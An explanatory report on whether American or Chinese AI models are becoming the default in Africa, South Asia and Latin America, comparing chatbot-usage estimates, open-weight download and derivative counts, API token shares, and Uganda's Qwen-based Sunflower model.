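# Which countries' AI models become the default in the Global South

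## What does it mean for a country's models to become the default?

A default model is the one a person, company or government uses unless they make an effort to choose another. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments, businesses and individuals in Africa, South Asia and Latin America mostly rely on these models. The country that supplies the default depends a good deal on who is choosing and for what purpose.

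Uganda's Parish Development Model is a state programme for people in subsistence economies, most of whom do not speak English, according to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*. Sunbird, a Ugandan developer, supplies the programme with machine translation. If a ministry wanted a chatbot to answer these people's questions in Luganda or Acholi, it could subscribe to a closed American model, or download a Chinese one and run it itself. It could also train either kind further on Ugandan text. African governments have already tried versions of all of these options.

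### Renting, downloading and retraining

Each route starts from a base model, a general-purpose model that others adapt into their own products. Training stores what the model learns in billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

The developer of a closed model does not release the weights. The ministry's software would send each question to the developer's servers through an API, a connection between programs, and the ministry would usually pay a fee per token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that models read and write. Rwanda took this approach in February 2026, when it signed a three-year memorandum under which Anthropic gives government developers access to its Claude models, along with training and API credits. Rwanda needs no special hardware for this, but its questions go to servers it doesn't control, and the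 provider controls how far a customer can customise the model, as Munga (2026) points out in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Sunbird built its Ugandan model, Sunflower, on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had also tested tools from Meta and Google, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026).

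Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on machines one owns or rents. It replaces the fee per token with a bill for computers and for people to maintain them, and that bill varies enormously with the size of the model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Qwen3 family runs from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). A model of about one billion can run on a phone, while the largest need powerful computers. Not everyone who uses an open-weight model downloads it. Alibaba and DeepSeek also offer their models through their own apps and APIs. A ministry that signed up for those would be in much the same position as Rwanda, because a foreign company would control the ministry's data and might hold it in China.

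Neither a rented model nor a downloaded one is likely to produce good Acholi without further training. When Sunbird's researchers asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a passport, it misread the question as one about distances in kilometres. The remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data for a language, task or style. (Engineers often keep that word for the later stages and call the first, bulk stage "continued pretraining".) *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird fine-tuned Qwen. The researchers first trained it on about 750 million characters of text they had collected, including out-of-print books, dictionaries and transcripts of more than 500 hours of radio talk shows. They then trained it on sample instructions with good answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers, to stop it repeating itself endlessly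 and inventing facts.

The bulk stage of training took about eight hours on eight high-end chips for the larger of the two Sunflower models. On a translation score that runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with a human translation, the average across 31 Ugandan languages rose from 0.19 for the original Qwen to 0.40 for Sunflower. The computing seems to have been easier than gathering the books and recordings, which had to come from people in Uganda.

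Sunflower is a derivative, or modified version, of Qwen. Copies that are only compressed to fit on smaller machines also count as derivatives. Sunbird AI lists one nine-billion-parameter Sunflower model in both full and compressed versions, so a count of derivatives can include the same work twice.

The same method works on American weights. Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy and the Lagos start-up Awarri Technologies fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on about 392 million tokens of English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, some of which they produced with Google Translate and OpenAI's models. The ministry called the result open-source in *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*, but under the licence in Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM*, an organisation with more than 1,000 active users must negotiate a commercial agreement. Some providers of closed models also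 allow fine-tuning through their APIs, but the customer cannot download the adapted model.

### What an open-weight release leaves out

An open-weight release normally comes without the training data. Munga makes the common mistake of assuming otherwise, writing that users can run such a model "with its full training data". The developers of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, the four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profiled, released weights, architecture and code. Sunbird could retrain Qwen without seeing the text Alibaba had trained it on. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, is one of the exceptions and publishes its training data along with its weights.

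The ministry can therefore change the model's behaviour, but it cannot check which texts about Uganda the model was trained on, and could not rebuild it from scratch. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls such releases "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

Sources disagree on whether a model must come with its training data to be called "open source". Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, writes that the definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that sets the standard for software, includes the training data. But when the Initiative published that definition in October 2024, BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) reported that it did not require the data to be open.

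### Three kinds of default

When people say American or Chinese AI is becoming the default, they may mean the chatbot users open, the base model developers build on, or the system a government buys. Different people make these decisions, and some are much easier to undo than others.

Users can choose their own chatbot, though institutions sometimes choose first. Anthropic's arrangement with Rwanda, for example, includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators. Chatbots are free or charge a monthly subscription, and switching means installing another app. But Landay argues that switching gets harder the longer people use a closed service, because they would leave behind more of their history and context.

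A few engineers pick the base model, and the people who use the finished product may never hear of it. Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, in *Artificial Intelligence*, presented Sunflower, which Sunbird built on Qwen 3, as "built by Ugandans, for Ugandans". The abstract of Sunbird's paper names Qwen 3, but few Ugandan farmers are likely to have read it. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, wrongly reported that Sunbird had made no public statement about building on Qwen.

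The weights are usually free, so the money goes on data, computing and staff. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons spent roughly $25,000 developing and maintaining a tool that searches legal records, using a Chinese model adapted with about a million files. Simons says a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. That comparison is Simons's own, and it appeared in *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), an article by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an obvious interest in presenting Chinese models favourably.

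A small team can change its base model, but it takes substantial work. Sunbird AI, whose Sunflower paper has 14 authors, has since released *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, a preview model based on Google's Gemma 4. It handles speech as well as text and covers 69 African languages. The team had to repeat continued pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, but text and recordings can be reused with any base model. Munga describes this as a switch from Qwen to Gemma, made partly because Google's small models need less computing power and can run on phones. But Sunbird has also released a newer Sunflower based on Qwen3.5, so it seems to be keeping both suppliers rather than replacing Qwen.

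When a government buys an AI system, officials choose on behalf of teachers, nurses and citizens, often for years at a time. Besides fees, the government must pay to train staff and connect the model to existing records and services. How easily it can switch supplier later depends on how much of the AI stack (the chips, data centres, cloud, models and applications that an AI service needs) it bought in one package. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A customer there might replace DeepSeek and still depend on Huawei. Lock-in occurs when changing supplier costs so much that users stay with the one they have.

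One country can easily have different defaults at each level. A Ugandan official might use ChatGPT at her desk while her ministry launches a national model built on Qwen. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes that Chinese models are becoming "the default foundations" for developers, which is evidence about base models but very little evidence about which apps people use.

### The suppliers

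Four American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells its main GPT models as closed services, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two others, its first open-weight language models in nearly six years. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, was one of the first large companies to publish weights, with Llama in February 2023. The Open Source Initiative considers Llama's license terms too restrictive to count as open source.

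The four main Chinese suppliers all publish their models' weights. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which comes in many sizes and, according to the company, supports 119 languages. DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, makes the models and chatbot that have spread since January 2025. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, with an emphasis on coding. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In August 2026, Stanford HAI described Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet.

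As of December 2025, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 all had standard permissive licences that allow commercial use and modification. Kimi K2's licence added a requirement to credit Moonshot, but only for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A ministry chatbot is unlikely to reach either threshold.

Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral, which also publishes weights. In December 2025, its Mistral Large 3 was the only model from outside China and the United States among the 25 highest-scoring open models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers.

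American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models private, as Scientific American observes, so the choice among the most capable models is roughly between closed American models and open Chinese ones. Among less capable models, which many African developers are considering, open American models such as Gemma and Llama compete directly with China's Qwen.

### Where the Global South begins and ends

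"Global South" usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The term is more political than geographical, since it includes India, which is entirely north of the equator, and excludes Australia. China's government considers China part of the Global South, but when the question is who supplies AI to whom, China belongs with the suppliers. Singapore often comes up in this debate because its national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship model, but it is too rich to qualify by income and is better treated as a comparison.

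Writers seldom say which countries they count as part of the Global South. Munga refers to "Africa and the Global South", as if Africa were not part of it. The definition matters most for statistics, because a usage figure that includes India's more than 1.4 billion people describes a very different population from one that leaves them out.

### Why the choice matters

Adopters care first about what a model costs, whether it works in their languages, and whether it will still be available next year. Continued availability depends largely on how the model is released. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers cannot take back weights they have published. Access to a closed model can end suddenly, and in 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Many governments now speak of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that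 they can control and that no foreign party can withdraw. Downloaded weights partly meet this goal, provided the machines that run them are not also foreign.

The supplier states want influence as well as customers. Washington's policy is to export the whole American AI stack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that America has to win the race for adoption as well as the race for innovation. Beijing wants to set the rules that govern AI use, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Beijing hopes the Global South will support its state-centred view of how to govern technology. It is far from obvious that popular models win that support. Munga warns against treating Qwen's popularity as support for China, because developers are taking what China offers and might take an American product if a competitive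 one were available.

A default model can also spread its makers' values. Landay worries that a few American and Chinese companies, training mostly on their own data in their own language, may bring one culture's outlook into everyone else's daily life. China raises a more specific concern. Meinhardt and colleagues write that its content rules affect developers' work from the collection of training data onwards. Investigators have found the resulting censorship fairly easy to remove, however. The China Media Project has asked Sunflower, a version of Qwen retrained on Ugandan books and radio, about China and Ugandan politics to see how much of the original model remains. Because outsiders do not have Alibaba's training data, they have to ask such questions and infer the causes from the answers.

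## Whose chatbots do people in the Global South use?

Most people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America who use a chatbot probably use an American one. The main Chinese alternative is DeepSeek's free chatbot, which is more popular in Africa than in most of the world but still seems to be a minority choice there. Nobody has a full count of chatbot users by country. The two broadest estimates come from website visits and activity on Windows computers, and both are least reliable where people mainly go online by phone.

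### Visits to chatbot websites

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits from 135 countries to the websites of the major American and Chinese chatbots. Monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American services received about 93% of them.

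Chinese services had done better earlier that year. After DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, visits to Chinese chatbots grew by 460% in two months, and their share of the world total rose from 3% to 13%. DeepSeek accounted for most of the rise. It doesn't seem to have taken much traffic from other services, because visits to both the American ones and the other Chinese ones kept growing. But the American figure for August leaves only about 7% of visits, or just over 500 million, for everyone else, so the Chinese share must have fallen to roughly half its peak or less by then.

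Chinese chatbots' share of visits varies widely by country. It passed 10% in 30 of 135 countries and 20% in 11, with the biggest gains in developing countries and in those with close political and economic ties to China. Chinese embassies have courted more governments on AI than American embassies have, and started earlier, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this has much influence on ordinary users.

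Website traffic figures measure visits, not people, so a student who opens ChatGPT's website 20 times a day counts as much as 20 people who each open DeepSeek's once. The figures also miss anyone who uses an app, or an assistant inside another program, which is a serious gap in countries where most people's only computer is a phone.

In June 2026, the American app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's share of the world market for AI assistants had fallen below 50% for the first time, according to *特稿丨格局重塑、技术主权、实体落地*, a Xinhua article by 冯 (2026). The article presents this as a shift from one dominant company to competition among many. The drop isn't evidence of a Chinese gain, since ChatGPT's rivals include the American assistants Gemini, Meta AI, Claude and Grok.

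### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Microsoft tries to estimate people instead of visits. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which gives the share of a country's working-age population (people aged 15 to 64) who use AI tools. In outline, they multiply three numbers:

share using AI = (share of Windows users who use AI) × (access to computers) × (scaling for phones)

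The first number comes from telemetry, the anonymised activity records that Windows machines send to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. The researchers look for visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen chatbot. They ignore anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, because such people may do most of their computing elsewhere. If unusually few users in a country share their records, the researchers blend that country's result with the world average.

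For the second number, they estimate how many computers and tablets a country has per working-age person and convert the result to a scale that starts at 0.1, which keeps the estimates for the poorest countries from falling close to zero. For the third number, they use each country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic from StatCounter, a web analytics company. The researchers assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as the rest of their browsing.

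Suppose that 20% of Windows users in a country use AI and that the country's score for computer access is 0.3. That gives 6% of working-age people using AI on a computer. If mobile traffic is one and a half times desktop traffic, 9% use it on a phone. The researchers treat computer and phone use as independent, so the overlap is 6% of 9%, or about half a percentage point, and the final estimate is about 14.5%. More than half of the users in this example come from the assumption about phones and would not appear in Microsoft's records.

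By this measure, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's definition of the Global South includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The gap was 12.1 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. It grew to 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026, when the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to a September 2026 article by InfoQuest, a Thai news agency. Those figures come from a later edition of Microsoft's report, released on 21 September 2026 (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026).

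Internet access explains much of the gap. Microsoft estimates that about 66% of people in the Global South have it, compared with 90% in the North. Misra and colleagues therefore also calculated AI use among internet users alone. Among the countries for which they had separate estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access averaged 23% by this measure, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. The table below combines their results with later figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

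| Country | Working-age people using AI, first half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | People online using AI, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 21.1% | 25.3% |
| Nigeria (regional average) | 8.7% | 9.3% | 22.2% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.1% | 21.7% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 20.1% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 10.3% | 33.5% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Colombia | 20.4% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
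| Mexico | 16.7% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 17.1% | 18.3% |

These numbers are less precise than they look, especially in Africa, because Microsoft pools countries where it has too little data. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has the same 9.3% as Ghana, Mali, Niger and eight others because all 12 figures are one West African average. Ethiopia, Uganda, Tanzania and five neighbours share an East African average of 6.8%. Dividing a regional average by one country's internet access can give implausible results. For example, the published table shows 55% of connected people in Burundi using AI, which is close to the figure for Singapore and far above Kenya's.

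Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely with the method. One survey found that 97.5% of online adults there had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world, while another major report put Kenyan AI use at 8.7% (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*). The lower figure is close to Microsoft's estimates for the whole working-age population. Counting only people who are online would raise Microsoft's figure to about 22%, which still leaves most of the difference unexplained. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the survey counts anyone who tried one tool once in the month. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on new technology than other Kenyans.

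### DeepSeek's share

Microsoft has also estimated DeepSeek's 2025 market share by country. It gives exact figures for only four countries: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. A map shows the rest in colour bands, from 5% or less to more than 25%. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions.

News organisations published conflicting figures for DeepSeek's market share in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. An Associated Press story, carried by ClickOrlando as *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, put it at 11% to 14% in both countries, as well as in Uganda and Niger, and at about 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria. Microsoft's text gives no figure for Ethiopia or Zimbabwe, so it is safer to say that DeepSeek had more than a tenth of the market in these countries than to quote an exact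 share.

Where few people use AI, even a large market share can be a small share of the population. If about 7% of working-age Ethiopians use AI and 14% of those use DeepSeek, DeepSeek reaches about one working-age Ethiopian in a hundred. In Cuba, where Microsoft estimates that 6.1% of working-age people use AI, DeepSeek's 49% share comes to about three in a hundred. These calculations assume that "market share" means share of users, but the report doesn't define the term.

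DeepSeek's share of 11% to 14% does not support the headline of an October 2025 Bloomberg feature cited in Microsoft's report, "China's DeepSeek Is Beating Out OpenAI and Google in Africa", at least among people who use chatbots, though the picture may differ among developers. Bright Simons, a Ghanaian entrepreneur and policy analyst, objects that nobody can rigorously measure DeepSeek's lead in Africa. Simons has a strong case, given the pooled averages and the guesswork about phones. The data are also poor in some of DeepSeek's best markets. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited telemetry from Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China.

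Microsoft is also an interested party. It sells its own chatbot, Copilot, has a large stake in OpenAI and, as ClickOrlando notes, has banned its employees from using DeepSeek. Figures that show China gaining ground support the argument of Microsoft's president that America must win the race for adoption. Juan Lavista Ferres, who runs the laboratory behind the estimates, told the Associated Press that the lab takes a broader view than the company's commercial interests. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the numbers. But while outsiders can download Microsoft's data on AI use in each country, the report shows DeepSeek's share in most countries only on a map.

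### Why both estimates can be right

RAND's 93% for American chatbots is mostly compatible with Microsoft's account of a Chinese surge in Africa because the two describe different things. RAND's figure is a share of all visits worldwide, so countries with heavy traffic dominate it. If Ethiopians made one in every thousand of those visits and all switched from American chatbots to DeepSeek, the world figure would change by a tenth of a percentage point.

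The two sources are compatible at the country level. Shares of 11% to 14% in several African countries and about half in Cuba and Belarus are consistent with RAND's finding that Chinese services passed 10% of visits in 30 countries and 20% in 11. The estimates need not match exactly, because one counts visits, the other starts from people at Windows computers, and they cover different months.

They also miss some of the same usage. Both probably understate China's share if many Africans use DeepSeek through an app on a cheap phone, and America's if many use Meta AI inside WhatsApp. RAND counted websites, and Microsoft's list of services includes Meta AI's own site but not WhatsApp. Neither source can show which error is larger, but WhatsApp has so many users that America's share could easily be the more understated.

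### Chatbots that people did not choose

Many people use the chatbot that the company behind their phone, messaging app or mobile data plan chose for them, and most had no reason to look for another.

In many places where DeepSeek is popular, it is a default chatbot on widely available phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando. Microsoft says DeepSeek and Huawei have also promoted the chatbot in Africa through partnerships and links with telecom services. It is hard to tell how much this has helped, because several of DeepSeek's strongest markets, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, are places where people have trouble getting American services. DeepSeek would probably have done well there without help from phone makers. It is also free, and users don't need the credit card that some Western services ask for.

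Most Android phones sold outside China carry Google's apps, whoever made them. This gives Gemini a route to people who buy Chinese phones, which do not always come with a Chinese chatbot. Huawei is an exception because American sanctions have kept Google's apps off its new phones since 2019.

Meta reaches people even more directly, because its assistant, Meta AI, is built into WhatsApp. People can use it from the search bar without installing another app or opening another account, which makes it the default for those who already spend the day in WhatsApp. In April 2024 Meta extended the assistant to Nigeria, Ghana, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Pakistan, among others, and it added India and much of Latin America later that year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps, though that total probably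 includes many people who tried it once out of curiosity.

In India, telecom companies have given away paid AI subscriptions. In July 2025, Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an American AI search service. That October, Reliance Jio and Google announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes its better Gemini models, for customers with unlimited 5G plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25. OpenAI responded without a telecom partner, offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to people in India who signed up during a promotional period that began in November 2025.

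All three offers promote American products, and they were large enough to shape the habits of a generation of Indian students. Airtel's first free one-year subscriptions were due to expire in July 2026 and OpenAI's in November, while Jio's earliest customers have until about April 2027. Many people will presumably switch to a free version instead of paying, but they can do that without changing chatbot, and by then the service will hold a year of their conversations. RAND's data end in August 2025, too early to show the effect of most of these giveaways.

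### Africa, South Asia and Latin America

AI use varies widely between African countries. South Africa is well ahead of the rest, with 23.1% of working-age people using AI in early 2026, which put it 46th of the 147 economies in Microsoft's ranking, according to IT-Online. Egypt was at 13.4% in late 2025, Kenya at 8.1% and Rwanda at 6.3%. Outside the countries that American companies do not serve, DeepSeek has made the most headway in Africa, though the evidence is also thinnest there. Because so few Africans use any chatbot yet, most of the continent's future users have not settled on one. A partnership with a phone maker or mobile operator could therefore matter more than DeepSeek's present share.

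India dominates any figure for South Asia. Microsoft estimates that 15.7% of India's working-age population of nearly a billion used AI in late 2025, or roughly 150 million people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. The two numbers use different definitions, but together they suggest that a large majority of Indian AI users have at least tried ChatGPT. Microsoft's estimates are lower for India's neighbours, at 13% in Nepal, 10.3% in Pakistan, 7.1% in Bangladesh and 6.6% in Sri Lanka. The sparse evidence on brands in these countries also favours OpenAI. When Misra and colleagues checked their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT", Sri Lanka, Nepal and Pakistan all ranked exceptionally high for searches. Sri Lanka's estimated use is oddly low given that interest, which may mean that Microsoft's method misses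 people who use ChatGPT on their phones.

Latin Americans use AI more than people in the other two regions. Costa Rica's usage rate was 26.5% in late 2025, close to the United States' 28.3%. Colombia, Chile and Argentina were at about 20% or slightly above, Mexico was at 17.8% and Brazil at 17.1%. OpenAI said in 2025 that Brazil was among its top three countries for weekly use of ChatGPT, and Peru and Panama also stood out for ChatGPT searches. Cuba is the clear exception, with DeepSeek holding about half of the market. But Cubans cannot ordinarily use the main American services, so DeepSeek's popularity there is weak evidence of what they would choose if they could.

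## Which models do developers and companies build on?

Developers who download a base model now pick a Chinese one more often than an American one, and Alibaba's Qwen is by far the most popular. Chatbot users pick American models more often. The download figures are global and do not show how many of these developers are in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. For those regions, the best evidence comes from individual companies whose choice of model is public. These companies use a mix of Chinese, American and French models, and some use more than one.

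### How Chinese models took the lead

Most of the data come from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place to publish and download open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

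Europe led at first, entirely because of Mistral's early models, which accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. The United States took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. China then took it with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, though developers had been moving to Qwen since version 2.5 came out in September 2024. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives used Qwen as their base and 11% used Llama. Qwen's share is larger than Mistral's or Meta's ever was, but both of those companies lost their lead quickly.

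Small models account for much of Qwen's popularity. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of the downloads in that group. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about 33 million downloads, as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek leads only among models with more than 250 billion parameters, which few African start-ups could afford to run themselves.

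### Why estimates of the American share differ

Published estimates of the American share of downloads range from about 16% to 36.5%. The lowest is from Stanford researchers, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The 36.5% figure is from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which uses the same data as the spring report in which Hugging Face (2026) put China's share at 41%. The last row of the table uses Lambert and Brand's totals.

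| Downloads counted | Period | China | United States | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models (Stanford) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 67.1% |
| All models (Hugging Face, spring report) | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| About 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 8% |

The last column probably explains most of the disagreement. According to Hugging Face, about half of all downloads over the past four years were of models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country. Studies that count those models separately will find much smaller shares for both China and the United States than studies that leave them out or assign them to the original model's country, for example by counting a hobbyist's compressed copy of Llama as American.

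The first two estimates are closer than they look, since both put China about 10% ahead of the United States. Lambert and Brand put it nearly 60% ahead, but they left out image generators and the small models that help software search text, many of them older and American. Their count is the most relevant for someone choosing a model on which to build a chatbot or translation tool.

### How many models derive from Qwen?

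In August 2026, Alibaba said that developers had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times and made more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's summer report, published a day earlier, gave much lower figures of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026 and 151,448 derivatives.

Hugging Face counts activity on its own site, while Alibaba counts downloads across all platforms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Those platforms include ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The period Alibaba's total covers is unclear, since Rai describes it as six months of downloads and eWeek as a cumulative figure. Qwen is well ahead on either count. Hugging Face recorded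 418 million downloads for Google's models over the same seven months and 227 million for Meta's.

Other platforms may also explain part of the gap in derivatives, but a looser definition of "derivative" could explain most of it. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted 113,000 models derived from Qwen and more than 200,000 with "Qwen" among their tags. If the same ratio held in August, about 268,000 models on Hugging Face alone would have had the tag.

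Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with one another. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day between January and July. That is roughly 40,000 in total, about the difference between the spring and summer figures. By the end of November there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the autumn report. The narrower count is therefore better for comparing suppliers. By that count, Qwen had slightly more derivatives in August than Google (82,506) and Meta (about 58,000) combined. DeepSeek, though much better known to the public, had only about 6,000 when Hugging Face published *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

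Many derivatives are compressed copies of existing models, which inflate the totals but don't explain Qwen's lead. The third-largest source in Hugging Face's summer count was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. Lambert and Brand excluded the most common formats for compressed copies and models with five or fewer downloads, and still found that 69% of new derivatives were built on Qwen.

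### What download counts leave out

Hugging Face records a download whenever someone's software requests a model file, so download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A company whose test system fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and stores it adds only one, even if it uses the model to serve a million customers.

Automated requests like these inflate download counts most for small models. Software downloaded one small text-search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to baeke.info (2026), which summarised the summer report. That is about three-quarters of the total for the Qwen family, yet only 5,156 users had "liked" the model on the site. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads of models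 whose size is known. Few of these small models could hold a useful conversation in English, let alone in a less widely spoken language such as Acholi.

The national shares are based on where a model's developer is located, not where the people downloading it live. Hugging Face observes that developers typically use models from their own region most, which suggests that much of Qwen's use is in China. Data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also suggest this. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese and American developers adopted new open models at similar rates at first, but growth levelled off sooner among the Americans.

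Derivatives are no better as a guide to who uses a model. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in that time, many of them adapted to run well on their own chips. A new derivative of a Chinese model may therefore be a Ugandan translation tool or a version released to promote American hardware.

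A widely downloaded model may also never end up in a product that customers use. DeepSeek's R1 had more downloads than any other model of its size, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim, surely exaggerating, that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They think more highly of two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of much of the coding work that companies pay Anthropic for.

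### The models that software actually calls

Usage data come closer to showing what developers rely on. OpenRouter, an American service, lets them send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one API and publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Closed models handled about two-thirds of its traffic in late 2025, according to a study OpenRouter published with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

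Chinese models have since overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. In the week of 3–9 August 2026, they processed 34.25 trillion of the service's 69 trillion tokens, just under half, and led American models for the 15th week in a row, according to Open Source For You. Earlier in the summer, the six most popular models on the service were all Chinese and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

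Lambert and Brand's figure for OpenRouter is higher, at 72.7% for Chinese models in January 2026, because they looked only at the ten most-used open models each month. That total excludes GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it does not measure China's share of the whole market.

Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. In autumn 2026, a million output tokens cost $4.40 from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $50 from Claude Fable 5, so the same budget bought about 11 times as much text from GLM. OpenRouter also offers some new models free for a time, which can cause sudden jumps in their token counts. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January.

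OpenRouter's customers are not typical, either. The service suits developers who like to compare models and switch between them. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and a ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't appear in the data. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, and closed models handled the rest. Neither company's published totals separate out the Global South.

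### Why Sunbird used both Qwen and Gemma

Sunbird AI in Uganda is a rare documented case of one team choosing both a Chinese and an American base model. Its Sunflower model covers more than 30 Ugandan languages and gives farmers weather updates and agricultural advice. Sunflower began with the Chinese model Qwen 3. Ernest Mwebaze, whom Xinhua credits with developing Sunflower, was already familiar with American AI as a former research scientist at Google. He tested Chinese and American models and found Qwen better at Ugandan languages, less expensive, and easier to customise with local data.

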